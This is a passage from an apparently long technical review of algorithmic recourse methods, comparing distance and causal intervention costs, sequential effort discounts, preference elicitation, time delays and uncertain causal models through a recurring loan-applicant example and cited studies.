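When constraints leave fewer options, the exact search fails more often, while iCARMA usually still finds an answer, but a less realistic one. The exact search's success rate falls partly because of its strict plausibility test. Without that test, the rate is higher but still falls as constraints are added.

Average cost changes much less, but this is misleading because the averages cover only successful recommendations and leave out people who lose recourse altogether. That may be why the average cost for iCARMA falls from 0.090 to 0.076 when people can change only one feature instead of two. A lender that reported only the average cost would miss the most important effect of the constraints, which is that some people are left without recourse.

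Soft constraints had little effect on success rates. When people ranked all four features, the exact search still succeeded for 96% of them, and iCARMA for more than 99%. The share of people whom iCARMA advised to act on their least preferred feature fell from 85% to about 4%. For the exact search, it fell only from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the cost rose with difficulty. So if someone ranks a feature last because they can't change it at all, a soft constraint may still leave them with useless advice.

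The paper concludes that soft constraints involve milder trade-offs than hard ones. This is clearly true of success rates, but less so of plausibility. With rankings, the share of plausible results from iCARMA fell from 89% to between 53% and 63%, lower than when hard constraints left people three features they could change.

Personal constraints also make the choice between the two measures more important. If the loan applicant says they can't make deposits, an intervention method still recommends the $10,000 raise, while a distance method holds the balance fixed and recommends a $25,000 raise. The wording of the question matters for the same reason. This applicant should answer yes to "Can your savings change?", because a raise would increase them, but no to "Can you put extra money into your savings?"

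## What if one change makes the next one easier, or takes time?

Suppose the loan applicant could take an evening course that would not raise their salary but would make a better-paid job easier to get. The lender's formula doesn't include courses, and in the causal model the course has no effect on salary or balance, so both measures treat it as extra effort with no benefit. But suppose a $10,000 raise costs 10,000 without the course and 5,000 after it, and the course costs 3,000. Taking the course first then reduces the total cost from 10,000 to 8,000.

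To find this plan, a recourse method must model how one action affects the cost of another, as well as how features affect each other. The total cost then depends on the order in which the person acts. Order also matters in the ordered explanations by Kanamori and colleagues, but only because changing one feature also changes others.

### Effort with a discount

Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, define the cost of a sequence of actions as:

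total cost = Σ bᵢ · gᵢ

Here bᵢ is the direct effort of action i, in whatever unit the modeller chooses, such as years of study or tuition fees. The discount gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the person's features just before the action. When gᵢ is 1, those features don't reduce the effort at all, and when it is 0, they reduce it to zero. The modeller supplies a graph whose arrows, such as one from education to job, carry these discounts. If several arrows lead to the same feature, the method averages their discounts.

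In their example, a 19-year-old shop worker in Germany with a high-school education wants a higher income. The accepted profile is a developer in the United States with a bachelor's degree. The direct effort is 15 for the move, 10 for the new job and 5 for the degree. A degree takes half the effort outside the United States, where tuition is cheaper. A developer job takes half the effort for someone already in the United States, and also for someone who already has a degree.

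If the person moves, then changes job, then studies, the total is 15 + 10 × 0.75 + 5 = 27.5. The 0.75 is the average of 0.5 for being in the United States and 1 for not yet having a degree. If they study, then move, then change job, the total is 5 × 0.5 + 15 + 10 × 0.5 = 22.5. Naumann and Ntoutsi calculate the totals for these two orders, and those for the other four follow from the same rules.

| Order | Degree | Move | Job | Total |
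|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, move, job | 2.5 | 15 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Degree, job, move | 2.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Move, degree, job | 5 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Move, job, degree | 5 | 15 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| Job, degree, move | 2.5 | 15 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Job, move, degree | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |

All six orders have the same feature distance because they start and end at the same points. They also have the same intervention cost if it is the sum of the direct changes, because the person makes the same three changes each time. In a fuller version of the example, the person cuts their working week from 40 hours to 10 while studying and later returns to 40. The feature distance leaves out this temporary cut, although it means living on much less pay for four years.

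A preparatory step is worth taking only if it saves more effort than it takes. Suppose the shop worker wants the developer job but plans to stay in Germany. Without a degree, the cost of getting the job is 10. With a degree first, the total cost is 2.5 + 7.5, which is also 10, so the degree saves only as much effort as it takes.

That result comes from the averaging rule. If the modeller deleted the arrow from location to job, the discount for having a degree would be 0.5 instead of 0.75, and the total would fall to 7.5. Nothing would have changed for someone who stays in Germany, but the advice would now include a degree. Multiplying the discounts would avoid this problem.

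### Choosing among sequences

Naumann and Ntoutsi minimise the sequence cost, Gower's distance and the number of times the plan changes each feature as separate objectives. The sequence cost covers the whole process. Gower's distance compares only the start and end points, so it can help to choose between different end points but not between different orders of changes. It also doesn't depend on anyone's estimates of effort.

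Their search program returns a set of plans in which any plan that is better than another on one objective is worse on at least one other. The median number of plans per person was seven for the US census records, where the aim was a predicted income above $50,000, and four for the German credit records. The person or an adviser then has to choose one plan.

Naumann and Ntoutsi compared their method with SYNTH, an earlier program that also searches for sequences of actions but returns only one. They picked 100 people from each dataset, but later dropped 15 from German credit because SYNTH either broke a constraint or found no plan for them. They limited the comparison to plans with at most two actions because SYNTH took too long to find longer ones. Their method usually found lower-cost plans on the census data. On German credit, the two methods were about even, with a slight advantage for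 theirs.

To make the comparison fair, Naumann and Ntoutsi counted only direct effort and left out the discounts. The results therefore show that the search works well, but they don't show that the discounts reflect real effort. The discounts did affect the order of actions. In the graph for the census data, more education makes it easier to increase capital gains, and no plan that used this graph put education after capital gains. But they drew the graph by hand, and for the German data they could not draw a meaningful one from the available actions.

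### Learning costs from a person's choices

The effort of a job change differs from person to person, and so does the help a degree would give. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* introduces PEAR, a program that estimates both by asking the person to choose between plans. It links costs through a cost correlation structure, a graph in which the cost of changing one feature depends on the current values of others:

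cost of changing feature k from sₖ to s′ₖ = wₖ · |s′ₖ − sₖ| + Σ wⱼₖ · sⱼ

The sum covers the features j that have arrows to k. Each individual has their own weights wₖ and wⱼₖ. In the example given with the formula, two features start at 1, and each action raises one of them to 2. The weights are w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and w₁₂ = 1.

- The first action alone costs 1 × 1 = 1.
- The second action alone costs 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5.
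- The first action followed by the second costs 1 + (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2) = 3.5.

The two separate costs add up to 2.5, which is also the total in the reverse order. In the original order, the total is 1 higher because the first action raises a feature that makes the second action harder. To represent a degree making a job easier to get, w₁₂ would have to be negative, and a large enough negative weight would make the cost negative. Naumann and Ntoutsi's discounts can't make the cost negative.

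The linked term also stays the same however small the change is. Raising the second feature by 0.01 instead of 1 would still cost 1.005. A constant term suits actions that take a fixed amount of effort, such as applying for a job, better than gradual ones such as saving.

PEAR starts with a probability distribution over the weights, which describes how costs vary in the population. It shows the person a few plans that would each reverse the decision and asks which they prefer. It assumes that people usually choose the plan that costs them least but sometimes make mistakes:

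P(choose plan I) = exp(−θ · C(I)) / Σ exp(−θ · C(I′))

The sum runs over all the plans offered, and θ sets how consistent the choices are. If θ is 1, a person who sees plans with costs of 1.5 and 2.5 picks the one with the lower cost 73% of the time. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards weights that would give the chosen plan a low cost.

For the next question, PEAR selects plans so that the person's favourite among them is likely to be good, given what it has learned so far. It also updates the person's features as if they had completed the first step of the plan they chose. Answers to later questions can then show how one change affects the cost of the next.

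### How much cheaper are the learned plans?

PEAR's developers tested it on the census data and a set of credit records. They measured regret, the extra cost of a plan compared with the best one they could find using the person's true weights. On their scale, 0 is the best plan and 1 is a plan based on the population's average weights. After ten questions, regret was 0.09 to 0.40 on the census data and 0.15 to 0.45 on the credit data. It was lowest when people saw four plans at a time and never made mistakes.

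Asking ten questions therefore removed between 55% and 91% of the extra cost of not knowing the person. The developers describe the resulting plans as at least 50% lower in cost, but these percentages apply to the extra cost, not to the total.

PEAR did cut total cost by about half in a separate comparison. On the census data, with occasional mistakes in people's choices, its plans had an average cost of 147, compared with 286 for FARE, the program that PEAR extends. FARE looks for plans with few steps rather than low cost, so part of the gain comes simply from minimising cost.

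The method of Naumann and Ntoutsi, run with average weights, is a closer comparison. Its average cost was 154 on the census data and 101 on the credit data, where PEAR's was 100. But it found successful plans for only 78% and 57% of people, respectively, compared with 100% and 89% for PEAR. The averages seem to leave out people without a successful plan, which would favour a method that fails on difficult cases.

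The developers also tested PEAR with every link removed from its graph, leaving it without information about how costs affect one another. This raised the average cost by 18% on the census data and 6% on the credit data. In these simulations, the links were useful but weren't essential.

These tests used only simulated people, whose weights were drawn at random and who chose according to the same cost formula that PEAR uses. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, 2024) tried a similar interface on 12 students. The students played fictional loan applicants and rated the interface, so the study did not test whether their answers matched real effort.

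### The price of modelling costs alone

PEAR's developers chose to model costs because causal effects are hard to establish. Working out from data whether a degree will increase someone's salary takes strong assumptions. They argue that it is much simpler to ask the person whether a degree would make a higher salary easier to get. This is convincing for actions the person has some experience of, but someone who has never had a degree can only guess how much one would help them find a job.

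PEAR also ignores downstream changes in features, because each action changes only its own feature. Suppose PEAR has correctly learned that saving a dollar is four times as hard for the loan applicant as earning one. It still assumes that a raise leaves the balance unchanged, so it recommends the $5,000 deposit, as a feature distance does, even though the $10,000 raise would take half the effort. Asking more questions about effort would not correct this, because the error is in PEAR's assumption about what a raise changes.

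A cost link can sometimes imitate the missing effect. If the first $3,000 of saving were free after a $10,000 raise, a plan to get the raise and then save $3,000 would cost 10,000, which is the correct intervention cost. But to set this discount, the modeller has to know that the applicant saves 30% of any raise, which is the kind of causal knowledge PEAR is meant to avoid needing.

A discount cannot represent a harmful effect, such as the extra spending in the example from Plečko and colleagues. The lender will refuse that person again even if the model describes their effort accurately.

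A method can use both kinds of causal link together. Naumann and Ntoutsi already allow side effects on features, such as the four years that a degree adds to a person's age. They suggest a causal model as one way to calculate these effects, but leave that to future work. After each action, a combined method would update all the features and use the new values to set the next discount. For example, a raise would increase savings, which might make it easier to pay for a course. The method would need the causal equations and information about the person's costs.

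### Effects that arrive late

Neither measure counts waiting as a cost unless time is part of the model. The German borrower's six-year wait had a cost only because age was one of his features. The equations for the loan applicant show how much a raise adds to the balance, but not when.

Suppose the balance rises to its new level in equal monthly steps over a year. After m months, each dollar of the raise has added 1 + 1.5 × m/12 to the lender's total, so the raise the applicant needs depends on when they reapply.

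| Months between the raise and the new application | Raise needed | Cheapest single action if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25,000 | $5,000 deposit |
| 2 | $20,000 | Either |
| 6 | $14,286 | Raise |
| 12 | $10,000 | Raise |

An applicant who reapplies immediately needs $25,000, the same as the feature distance, because none of the extra pay has reached the savings account. The intervention measure's figure of $10,000 is right only for someone who can wait a year. The difference between the two measures therefore depends partly on when the lender reassesses the applicant.

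Beretta and Cinquini (2023), in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, propose adding the delay to the cost:

cost = cₛ + λ · cₜ

Here cₛ is the ordinary cost of the changes, cₜ is the time until they take effect, and λ is the weight on each unit of waiting. If each month of waiting counts as much as $800 of extra salary, the $10,000 raise with a year's wait costs 19,600, a $14,286 raise with a six-month wait costs 19,086, and the deposit costs 20,000. The applicant's best option is the larger raise with the six-month wait, because it has the lowest total cost.

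To calculate cₜ, Beretta and Cinquini label each arrow in the causal graph with a response time. They suggest either the delay along the longest path from the action to the outcome or the average delay over all the paths, weighted by the strength of each effect. For the loan applicant, the direct path from salary to the lender's total has strength 1 and no delay. The path through savings has strength 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and takes 12 months. The longest path gives 12 months, and the weighted average is (1 × 0 + 1.5 × 12) / 2.5 = 7.2 months.

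The average is less sensitive to a slow path that hardly matters, but it can mislead someone who makes the smallest sufficient change. The smallest sufficient raise, $10,000, succeeds only after its full effect has arrived. After 7.2 months, it has added only $1,800 to the balance, so the total is 85,000 + 5 × 26,800 = 219,000 and the lender refuses.

Another problem with the average is that path strengths can cancel out in the denominator when some paths help and others hurt. Beretta later corrected the formula to use the absolute values of the strengths.

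An applicant may also have a deadline. Beretta and Cinquini give the example of someone who must buy a house and move in within two months of applying. A method would then search for the lowest-cost action that takes effect in time. In Beretta's later account, a shorter deadline reduces the number of features that count as actionable, so getting a degree might be an option for one applicant but not for another with the same qualifications but less time.

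### Does ignoring time favour slow actions?

Beretta and Cinquini argue that an intervention cost without time tends to favour features near the start of causal chains. In their example, college improves a person's skills and skills raise their salary:

skills := a × college + U₁

salary := b × skills + U₂

One unit of college adds a × b to salary, while one unit of skills adds b. If a unit of each counts equally toward the size of the intervention and a is greater than 1, the smallest intervention that raises salary by a given amount is going to college. But a training course would probably improve the person's skills years sooner. Feature distance doesn't have this bias toward college, because it leaves out college's effects on other features.

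To test the argument, they simulated 10,000 people using equations built around the variables in the German credit data. For each unit of cost, education raised the average credit outcome by 0.181 on a scale from 0 to 1, and income raised it by 0.137. A method that ignored time would therefore recommend education before income.

This shows that the bias can occur, but not how common it is. In Beretta and Cinquini's equations, one unit of education adds 24 to income, and one unit of income adds 17 to the score behind the credit outcome. These large coefficients make effects grow quickly along the chain. In an earlier causal model of the same variables, which they criticise as too noisy, education had almost no effect and income had the largest.

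The scale used to measure cost also matters. The experiment measured cost in standard deviations of each feature's noise term. If it had used standard deviations of the features themselves, a change to income would raise the score about 45% more than an equally costly change to education, because income varies much more. The experiment also compares only the effects of actions at equal cost, without applying the proposed time cost. Beretta later described this treatment of time as "shallow".

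### Advice that stops working

A plan that takes years can fail even if the person carries it out perfectly, because other things change in the meantime. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who gets a degree on a lender's advice. By the time she graduates, the degree may no longer be enough for a loan. Asking for new advice doesn't solve the problem, because that advice will also take time to follow.

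In the loan example, suppose rising rent reduces the applicant's balance by $100 a month. After a year, the balance is $1,200 lower than it would have been, and the lender's total is 6,000 lower. With a $10,000 raise, the applicant reaches only 219,000 and is refused. They would have needed a raise of 31,000 / 2.5 = $12,400.

De Toni and colleagues prove that no method can calculate a person's future structural counterfactual exactly unless the noise terms have no variance. Even if we know every equation, we can't predict next year's car repair from the applicant's present features, although we can work out that their balance is $2,500 above the savings rule today. No method can therefore guarantee the lowest-cost action for an individual, even if nothing changes on average.

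Advice for a group of similar people is less likely to become outdated than advice for one person. If the distribution of the population's features is stable over time, the best action for the group today will still be the best one later, but it may not be if the features follow a trend.

De Toni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed safety margin, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail. The $12,400 raise is enough if the balance falls by $100 a month for a year, but if the balance falls by $200 a month, the applicant needs a $14,800 raise.

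They propose forecasting the person's features at the time the action takes effect, then searching for an action that works across the range of forecasts. They tested this on three datasets after adding artificial trends. The table shows the share of recommended actions that succeeded at the last time step. For the other methods, the range covers two sizes of safety margin.

| Dataset | Independent features | Causal, individual advice | Causal, group advice | Causal, with forecasts |
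|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 13–17% | 7–24% | 15–39% | 72% |
| Census income | 88–93% | 78–86% | 54–97% | 96% |
| Reoffending | 43–51% | 63–74% | 79–87% | 78% |

On the loan data, knowing how features affect one another gave little protection against the trend. The forecasts helped much more, though the success rate had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points between runs. They gave no clear advantage on the census data. On the reoffending data, the forecasts underestimated the trend, and group advice with the smaller safety margin did better.

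The forecasts also changed which features the advice covered. In the loan data, income followed a trend, and only the method with forecasts included income in its advice. In the census data, that method recommended changing only working hours, while the method for group advice also recommended more education.

De Toni and colleagues could not test their method on people who had reapplied, because banks rarely release records that follow the same applicants over time. The method addresses only whether advice will still work. Its cost function adds nothing for the wait, so it assigns the same cost to a plan that takes three months and an equally demanding one that takes three years.

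## What if the causal model is unknown or wrong?

So far, every intervention cost for the loan applicant has depended on the applicant saving 30% of any extra salary. A lender is unlikely to know this percentage. If it assumes 30% but the applicant saves 10%, a $10,000 raise adds $1,000 to the balance instead of $3,000. The total is then 85,000 + 5 × 26,000 = 215,000, which is 10,000 short, and the lender refuses again. The applicant needed a raise of 25,000 / 1.5 = $16,667.

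Either change suggested by feature distance, a $25,000 raise or a $5,000 deposit, reaches the required 225,000 at every savings rate in the table.

| True savings rate | Total after a $10,000 raise | Total after a $25,000 raise | Total after a $5,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 210,000 | 225,000 | 225,000 |
| 10% | 215,000 | 237,500 | 225,000 |
| 30% | 225,000 | 262,500 | 225,000 |
| 50% | 235,000 | 287,500 | 225,000 |

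The most serious objection to intervention cost is that the causal model may be unknown or wrong. The measure requires a causal graph, which shows which features affect which others, and equations for the size of each effect, but lenders rarely have either.

### Do distance methods avoid the problem?

Karimi and colleagues accept that their method's main limitation is its reliance on the true causal model. They reply that the same criticism applies to any method that recommends actions in the real world. Distance methods also make causal assumptions, either that features don't affect one another or that people can hold the features they aren't changing fixed at no cost. Because these assumptions usually go unstated, the advice can look more reliable than it is.

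The reply is right that a lender cannot give advice without making causal assumptions. A savings rate of 0% is an assumption about the applicant, just as 30% is. But a model with no causal links may give safer advice than a model with the wrong ones. If the lender overestimates a helpful downstream effect, the applicant is refused again. Ignoring downstream effects leads to another refusal only when they hurt the applicant, as in the income and spending example. A lender that knows only the direction of the effects can therefore often tell whether distance-based advice is safe, but it needs to know much more to calculate an intervention cost.

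### Why a known graph is not enough

With the right causal graph and no hidden confounders, a lender can estimate from data how salary affects savings on average. But recourse requires a prediction for one person, and Plečko and colleagues use two models to show that even unlimited data may not be enough to make that prediction.

Suppose X is 1 for people who take a training course and 0 for everyone else, W is a test score, and the classifier accepts scores of 1 or more. U is a standard normal noise term, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

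- Model A: W = U without the course, and W = 1 + U with it.
- Model B: W = U without the course, and W = 1 − U with it.

Both models give the same distribution of scores among people who take the course. A randomised trial would also give the same result under either model, with half of the people assigned to the course passing.

Suppose someone has not taken the course and has a score of 0.5, so their U is 0.5. Under model A, the course would raise their score to 1.5 and the classifier would accept them. Under model B, their score would stay at 0.5. The course preserves people's ranking in model A and reverses it in model B. A trial cannot distinguish the two models because it observes each participant only with the course or only without it.

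*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a person acts on a feature that affects other features, no amount or type of data can, in general, guarantee recourse unless the true equations are known. In the paper's example, two models agree on all observational and experimental data, but one predicts that a person's third feature would be 0 and the other that it would be K, which can be any positive whole number. Even knowing the true equations is sometimes not enough, because several values of the noise may fit the same person.

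The calculations for the loan applicant avoid this problem by assuming that noise is added to each equation, which rules out model B. Ordinary data cannot confirm that assumption. The calculation for the deposit doesn't need it, because the deposit affects no other feature.

### Requiring a high chance of success

Since a guarantee is usually out of reach, Karimi and colleagues look for the lowest-cost action that is likely to succeed. Their method for individuals still assumes a known graph and additive, normally distributed noise. But instead of fitting a single equation for each feature, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that covers a whole range of curves compatible with the data. Each action then leads to a distribution of possible classifier scores, and the method requires:

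average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

A larger γ makes the advice more cautious. To see the effect on the loan applicant, apply the same rule to the lender's total. Suppose the lender estimates the savings rate at 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A raise of r adds 2.5r to the total on average, with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.1 × r = 0.5r, so the rule becomes:

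2.5r − γ × 0.5r ≥ 25,000

With γ = 0, the answer is again $10,000, which succeeds about half the time. With γ = 2, it is $16,667, which succeeds about 98% of the time and is enough even if the applicant saves only 10%. If saving a dollar is four times as hard as earning one (w = 4), the deposit costs 20,000 and is the better option once γ exceeds 2.5. Greater caution therefore favours actions without downstream effects, and here it gives the same advice as an L1 distance.

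### Using the average for similar people

Karimi and colleagues also propose a method that makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on the people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect.

The method must not also match people on features that the action can affect, as an example from Plečko and colleagues shows. A person has four features, all equal to 0, and needs three of them to equal 1. They plan to set the first and fourth to 1. The third becomes 1 only if the first is 1 and a hidden coin has landed heads. If an analyst estimates the chance of success from people whose first and fourth features are 1 but whose second and third are 0, the estimate is zero, because the coin landed tails for everyone in that group. But this person's third feature would be 0 whichever way the coin had landed, because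 their first feature is 0, so their true chance is 50%.

A raise affects the loan applicant's balance, so the subpopulation method ignores the present balance, including the $2,500 above what the savings rule predicts. Someone with an average balance for their salary needs to earn $90,000, since 2.5 × 90,000 = 225,000, so the method recommends a $15,000 raise instead of $10,000. With γ = 2 and the $2,500 standard deviation from the earlier simulation, it recommends $25,000, the same raise as minimizing feature distance gives. The average-based $15,000 is too little for someone with the same salary but only $20,000 in the bank, who needs a $20,000 raise.

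### How often does advice from estimated equations fail?

Karimi and colleagues simulated loan applicants with seven features, gave every method the true causal graph, and checked the recommendations against the true equations. The table shows the share of recommendations that succeeded and their average cost. Cost is based on the size of the direct changes as a percentage of each feature's range.

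| How the method models downstream effects | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%, cost 15.8 | 100%, cost 11.0 | 100%, cost 15.2 |
| One linear equation per feature | 19%, cost 15.4 | 80%, cost 11.0 | 94%, cost 15.6 |
| One fitted curve per feature | 41%, cost 15.6 | 87%, cost 11.1 | 92%, cost 15.1 |
| A range of curves per feature | 100%, cost 18.0 | 100%, cost 11.7 | 100%, cost 16.3 |
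| Average for similar people | 94%, cost 23.7 | 95%, cost 12.0 | 100%, cost 17.9 |

With the linear classifier, four out of five recommendations based on linear equations failed, although they cost only 3% less on average than the correct ones. Many probably fell just short, since minimum-cost actions leave no margin for error. Making recommendations reliable raised the cost by 14% when they were based on a range of curves and by 50% when they were based on the average for similar people.

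Karimi and colleagues also conclude that single estimates can lead to recommendations with a higher cost than necessary, but this effect was small. The largest average excess was 6%, in a separate simulation where the noise was not additive. The subpopulation method did best in that simulation. All of its recommendations succeeded, compared with 95% of those based on the range of curves.

The comparison leaves out distance methods because it is unclear whether they should let downstream features change, or what cost they should assign to holding those features fixed. The results therefore show that wrong equations can ruin causal advice, but not whether an imperfect causal model is better than one with no links between features.

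### If circumstances change before the next attempt

The individual method holds a person's noise terms fixed, while the subpopulation method ignores what can be inferred about the person from their downstream features. Karimi and colleagues suggest using the first when noise mostly represents lasting facts about the person, and the second when it represents circumstances that may change. Plečko and colleagues allow for both by splitting each noise term into a part that stays fixed and a part that is redrawn before the next decision.

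In their exam example, a student's score is:

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours count as 1 if the student attends and 0 otherwise, ability, stress and sleep each have a standard normal distribution, and the pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0. If nothing else changes, attending will raise the score to exactly 1, a pass. But if ability stays the same while stress and sleep vary, the new score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3, so the chance of passing is 50%. If we also knew that the student's ability was 1, the chance would be 92%. Plečko and colleagues give 76% because they leave out the factor of 2 on ability.

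The same thing can happen to the loan applicant. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in their balance now and when they reapply, and assume that the noise is normally distributed. These are the results of a $10,000 raise:

| ρ | Expected total | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225,000 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 223,750 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 218,750 | 28% |
| 0 | 212,500 | 16% |

The applicant's balance is unusually high for their salary, so if circumstances change, it will probably move closer to normal. A $5,000 deposit on top of their usual saving has the same chances of success, because it leads to the same distribution of totals. The deposit protects the applicant against a wrong savings rate but not against changing circumstances. The $25,000 raise would succeed at least 97% of the time at all four correlations, because it is much larger than necessary.

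### Predicting where a person will end up

To make predictions from ordinary data, Plečko and colleagues assume what they call post-recourse stability. It has two conditions:

- The noise terms of features that the action does not affect stay the same.
- For features downstream of the action, the fixed part of the noise stays the same, and the changing part comes from the same distribution as before.

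The second condition fails if, for example, people do better at a test simply because they have taken it before. If both hold, the distribution of a downstream feature among people with given causes will be the same after recourse as in the existing data. The lender then knows how balances vary among people who earn $85,000, but not where this applicant will fall in that range. Plečko and colleagues estimate this in four steps:

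1. Use existing data to estimate the distribution of each feature for given values of its causes.
2. Find the person's percentile in that distribution. The loan applicant's balance is one standard deviation above average for their salary, at about the 84th percentile.
3. Draw many possible future percentiles with a copula, a function that links the percentiles of two variables. In the Frank copula that they use, the strength of the link depends on a parameter τ. The percentile stays the same if τ is 1 and is unrelated to the old one if τ is 0.
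4. Convert each percentile into a feature value, given the new values of the causes, and count how often the classifier accepts the result.

The expected percentile equals the present one only when τ is 1, although they state that this holds for any τ between 0 and 1. At lower positive values, people tend to move towards the middle, as the loan applicant does.

In the training course example, models A and B correspond to τ = 1 and τ = −1, so ordinary data cannot determine τ. The lender has to try several values and see how much the chance of success changes. Plečko and colleagues did this with data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit, using values of τ from 0.7 to 1. The predicted scores spread out more as τ fell, but nothing in the data showed which spread was right.

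### Learning from people who reapply

A lender can estimate τ if it has records of the same people before and after they act. If each person's noise terms barely changed in between, these records approximate the counterfactuals, which an ordinary trial can't measure. People who scored 0.5 before taking the training course would score about 1.5 afterwards under model A and about 0.5 under model B.

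Plečko and colleagues also use such records to test the copula. They simulated follow-up data based on the home equity records, with 5,000 ordinary observations and 500 people observed again after acting. When the copula was correct, the test rejected it about as often as chance would predict. When they changed the simulation so that everyone's percentile could only rise, the test usually rejected the copula.

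In that case, they propose learning the effects directly from the follow-up records. They predict each feature's new value from its old value and the old and new values of its causes. In a linear model with enough data, including the old values reduces the variance of the prediction error by a fraction ρ², or a quarter when ρ is 0.5.

On 50 simulated test cases, this method came closest to the true distribution of outcomes. A method that ignored people's old values came second, and the copula, which wrongly assumed stability, came last. Plečko and colleagues had no real follow-up data for these tests, and their methods require the correct graph and no hidden confounders. The methods also assume that whether a refused person follows the advice depends only on recorded features, which would be wrong if, for example, unusually motivated people were more likely to act.

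### When several graphs fit the data

The data may also fit more than one graph, such as the reversed loan model, where savings affect salary. Under that model, a $10,000 raise would add nothing to the applicant's balance and leave them 15,000 short.

Li and colleagues look for actions that succeed under every graph in a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same statistical independences among the features. For the loan applicant with w = 4, the lowest-cost action that works under both models is a raise of about $5,100 and a deposit of about $2,450, with a total cost of about 14,900. If salary drives savings, a raise alone is enough, at a cost of 10,000. We can rule out the reversed model here because a deposit does not increase anyone's pay, and doing so reduces the applicant's cost by about a third.

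Sometimes no action works under every graph. Suppose a person can change only one feature, which is linked to the only feature the classifier uses, but we don't know which one affects the other. If the classifier's feature affects the changeable one, nothing the person does will change the decision. Li and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which all 100 people could receive robust advice when there were 15 possible graphs, but none could when there were 20.

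They therefore also propose a weaker requirement, that the action succeed under a chosen share of the graphs. The table compares both requirements with picking one graph at random. Each setting has 1,000 refused people. The required share is 80% in the first two settings and 50% in the loan settings.

| Setting | One random graph | Every graph | Chosen share of graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 6 graphs | 945 advised, 41% failed | 906 advised, 1% failed | 925 advised, 5% failed |
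| 20 features, 20 graphs | 433 advised, 58% failed | 341 advised, 26% failed | 436 advised, 58% failed |
| Loan, 4 graphs | 946 advised, 4% failed | 937 advised, 1% failed | 937 advised, 3% failed |
| Loan, 8 graphs, no direct change to savings | 143 advised, 15% failed | 19 advised, 11% failed | 202 advised, 8% failed |

In the setting with 20 features, requiring success under every graph helped the most people despite giving advice to fewer, with 251 successes compared with 181 for a random graph. In the last loan setting, the same requirement helped only 17 people, while the weaker requirement helped 186.

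Advice that seemed to work under every candidate graph could still fail, even though the true graph was always among them, because Li and colleagues estimated the equations for each graph from only 128 observations. When they used the true equations in similar settings, all such advice succeeded. With 20 graphs, the weaker requirement also allowed an action to fail under four of them, and the true graph could be one of the four.

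Advice required to succeed under every graph had a higher cost than advice based on one random graph. With a Euclidean cost, the increase was about 2% in the loan setting with four graphs, 12% with three features and 30% with 20 features. With three features, linear equations and a weighted L1 cost, the increase was about 70%, although most of the advice based on one random graph failed.

A lender can give more weight to graphs it considers more likely, but fewer people may succeed if it favors a wrong graph. In a test with 500 people, Li and colleagues deliberately gave 80% of the weight to a wrong graph that made actions look more effective than they were. The number of people who received advice rose from 205 to 258, but the number who succeeded fell from 162 to 38.

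### Small errors in a person's features

Advice can also fail when the causal model is right but the person's recorded features are slightly wrong. Suppose the loan applicant's balance is $24,500, not the recorded $25,000. After a $10,000 raise, their total is 222,500 and the lender refuses. An $11,000 raise would have been enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proved that minimum-cost advice is typically this fragile. They consider advice that also works for people with slightly different features.

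They use the causal model to decide which people count as similar. If the applicant's salary were $1,000 lower, their balance would also be $300 lower, so the total would fall by 2,500 and the applicant would need an $11,000 raise. This makes sense if the applicant's pay might really be lower. If the salary was only mistyped and the balance is correct, the total falls by just 1,000, and a $10,400 raise is enough.

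Li and colleagues note that this approach assumes the causal graph and equations are known. A lender that is unsure of the savings rate therefore needs a further margin. To allow for both a savings rate of 10% and a balance $500 lower than recorded, the applicant would need a raise of 27,500 / 1.5 = $18,333. At w = 4, the raise would still cost less than the required deposit of $5,500, which would cost 22,000.

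## Does either measure match what people find hard?

The loan examples have mostly assumed that saving a dollar takes the applicant four times as much effort as earning one, a figure that comes from a simulation rather than from borrowers. Both measures are proxies for effort, but researchers have rarely checked them against what people find hard. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which only 21% of studies included any evaluation by users.

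Some papers still equate distance with effort. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* describes Gower's distance as reflecting "the physical or financial effort" needed to overturn a decision. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) rejects this usage, arguing that effort should depend only on a person's history, not on the model. That definition suits judgements about what someone has already done, but advice about what to do next has to address the work ahead, which depends on where the lender sets its threshold.

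### Distance and willingness to act

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) ran the largest direct test of feature distance, reported in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*. They recruited 362 working people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no existing loans. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income, and submitted real details such as their education, job and working hours. Two weeks later, they all received a rejection and five suggested plans.

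Each plan listed the differences between the participant and a real person whose income was high enough for the loan, taken from a pool of 4,057 profiles. One of the five profiles differed from the participant in as few features as possible (L0), and another was among the nearest by range-scaled L1 distance. The researchers picked the other three at random to cover a wide range of distances. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection ("acceptance" in the study) and whether they would carry it out. The researchers removed 72 plans that included a change the participant considered impossible, and analyzed 1,738 ratings of each kind.

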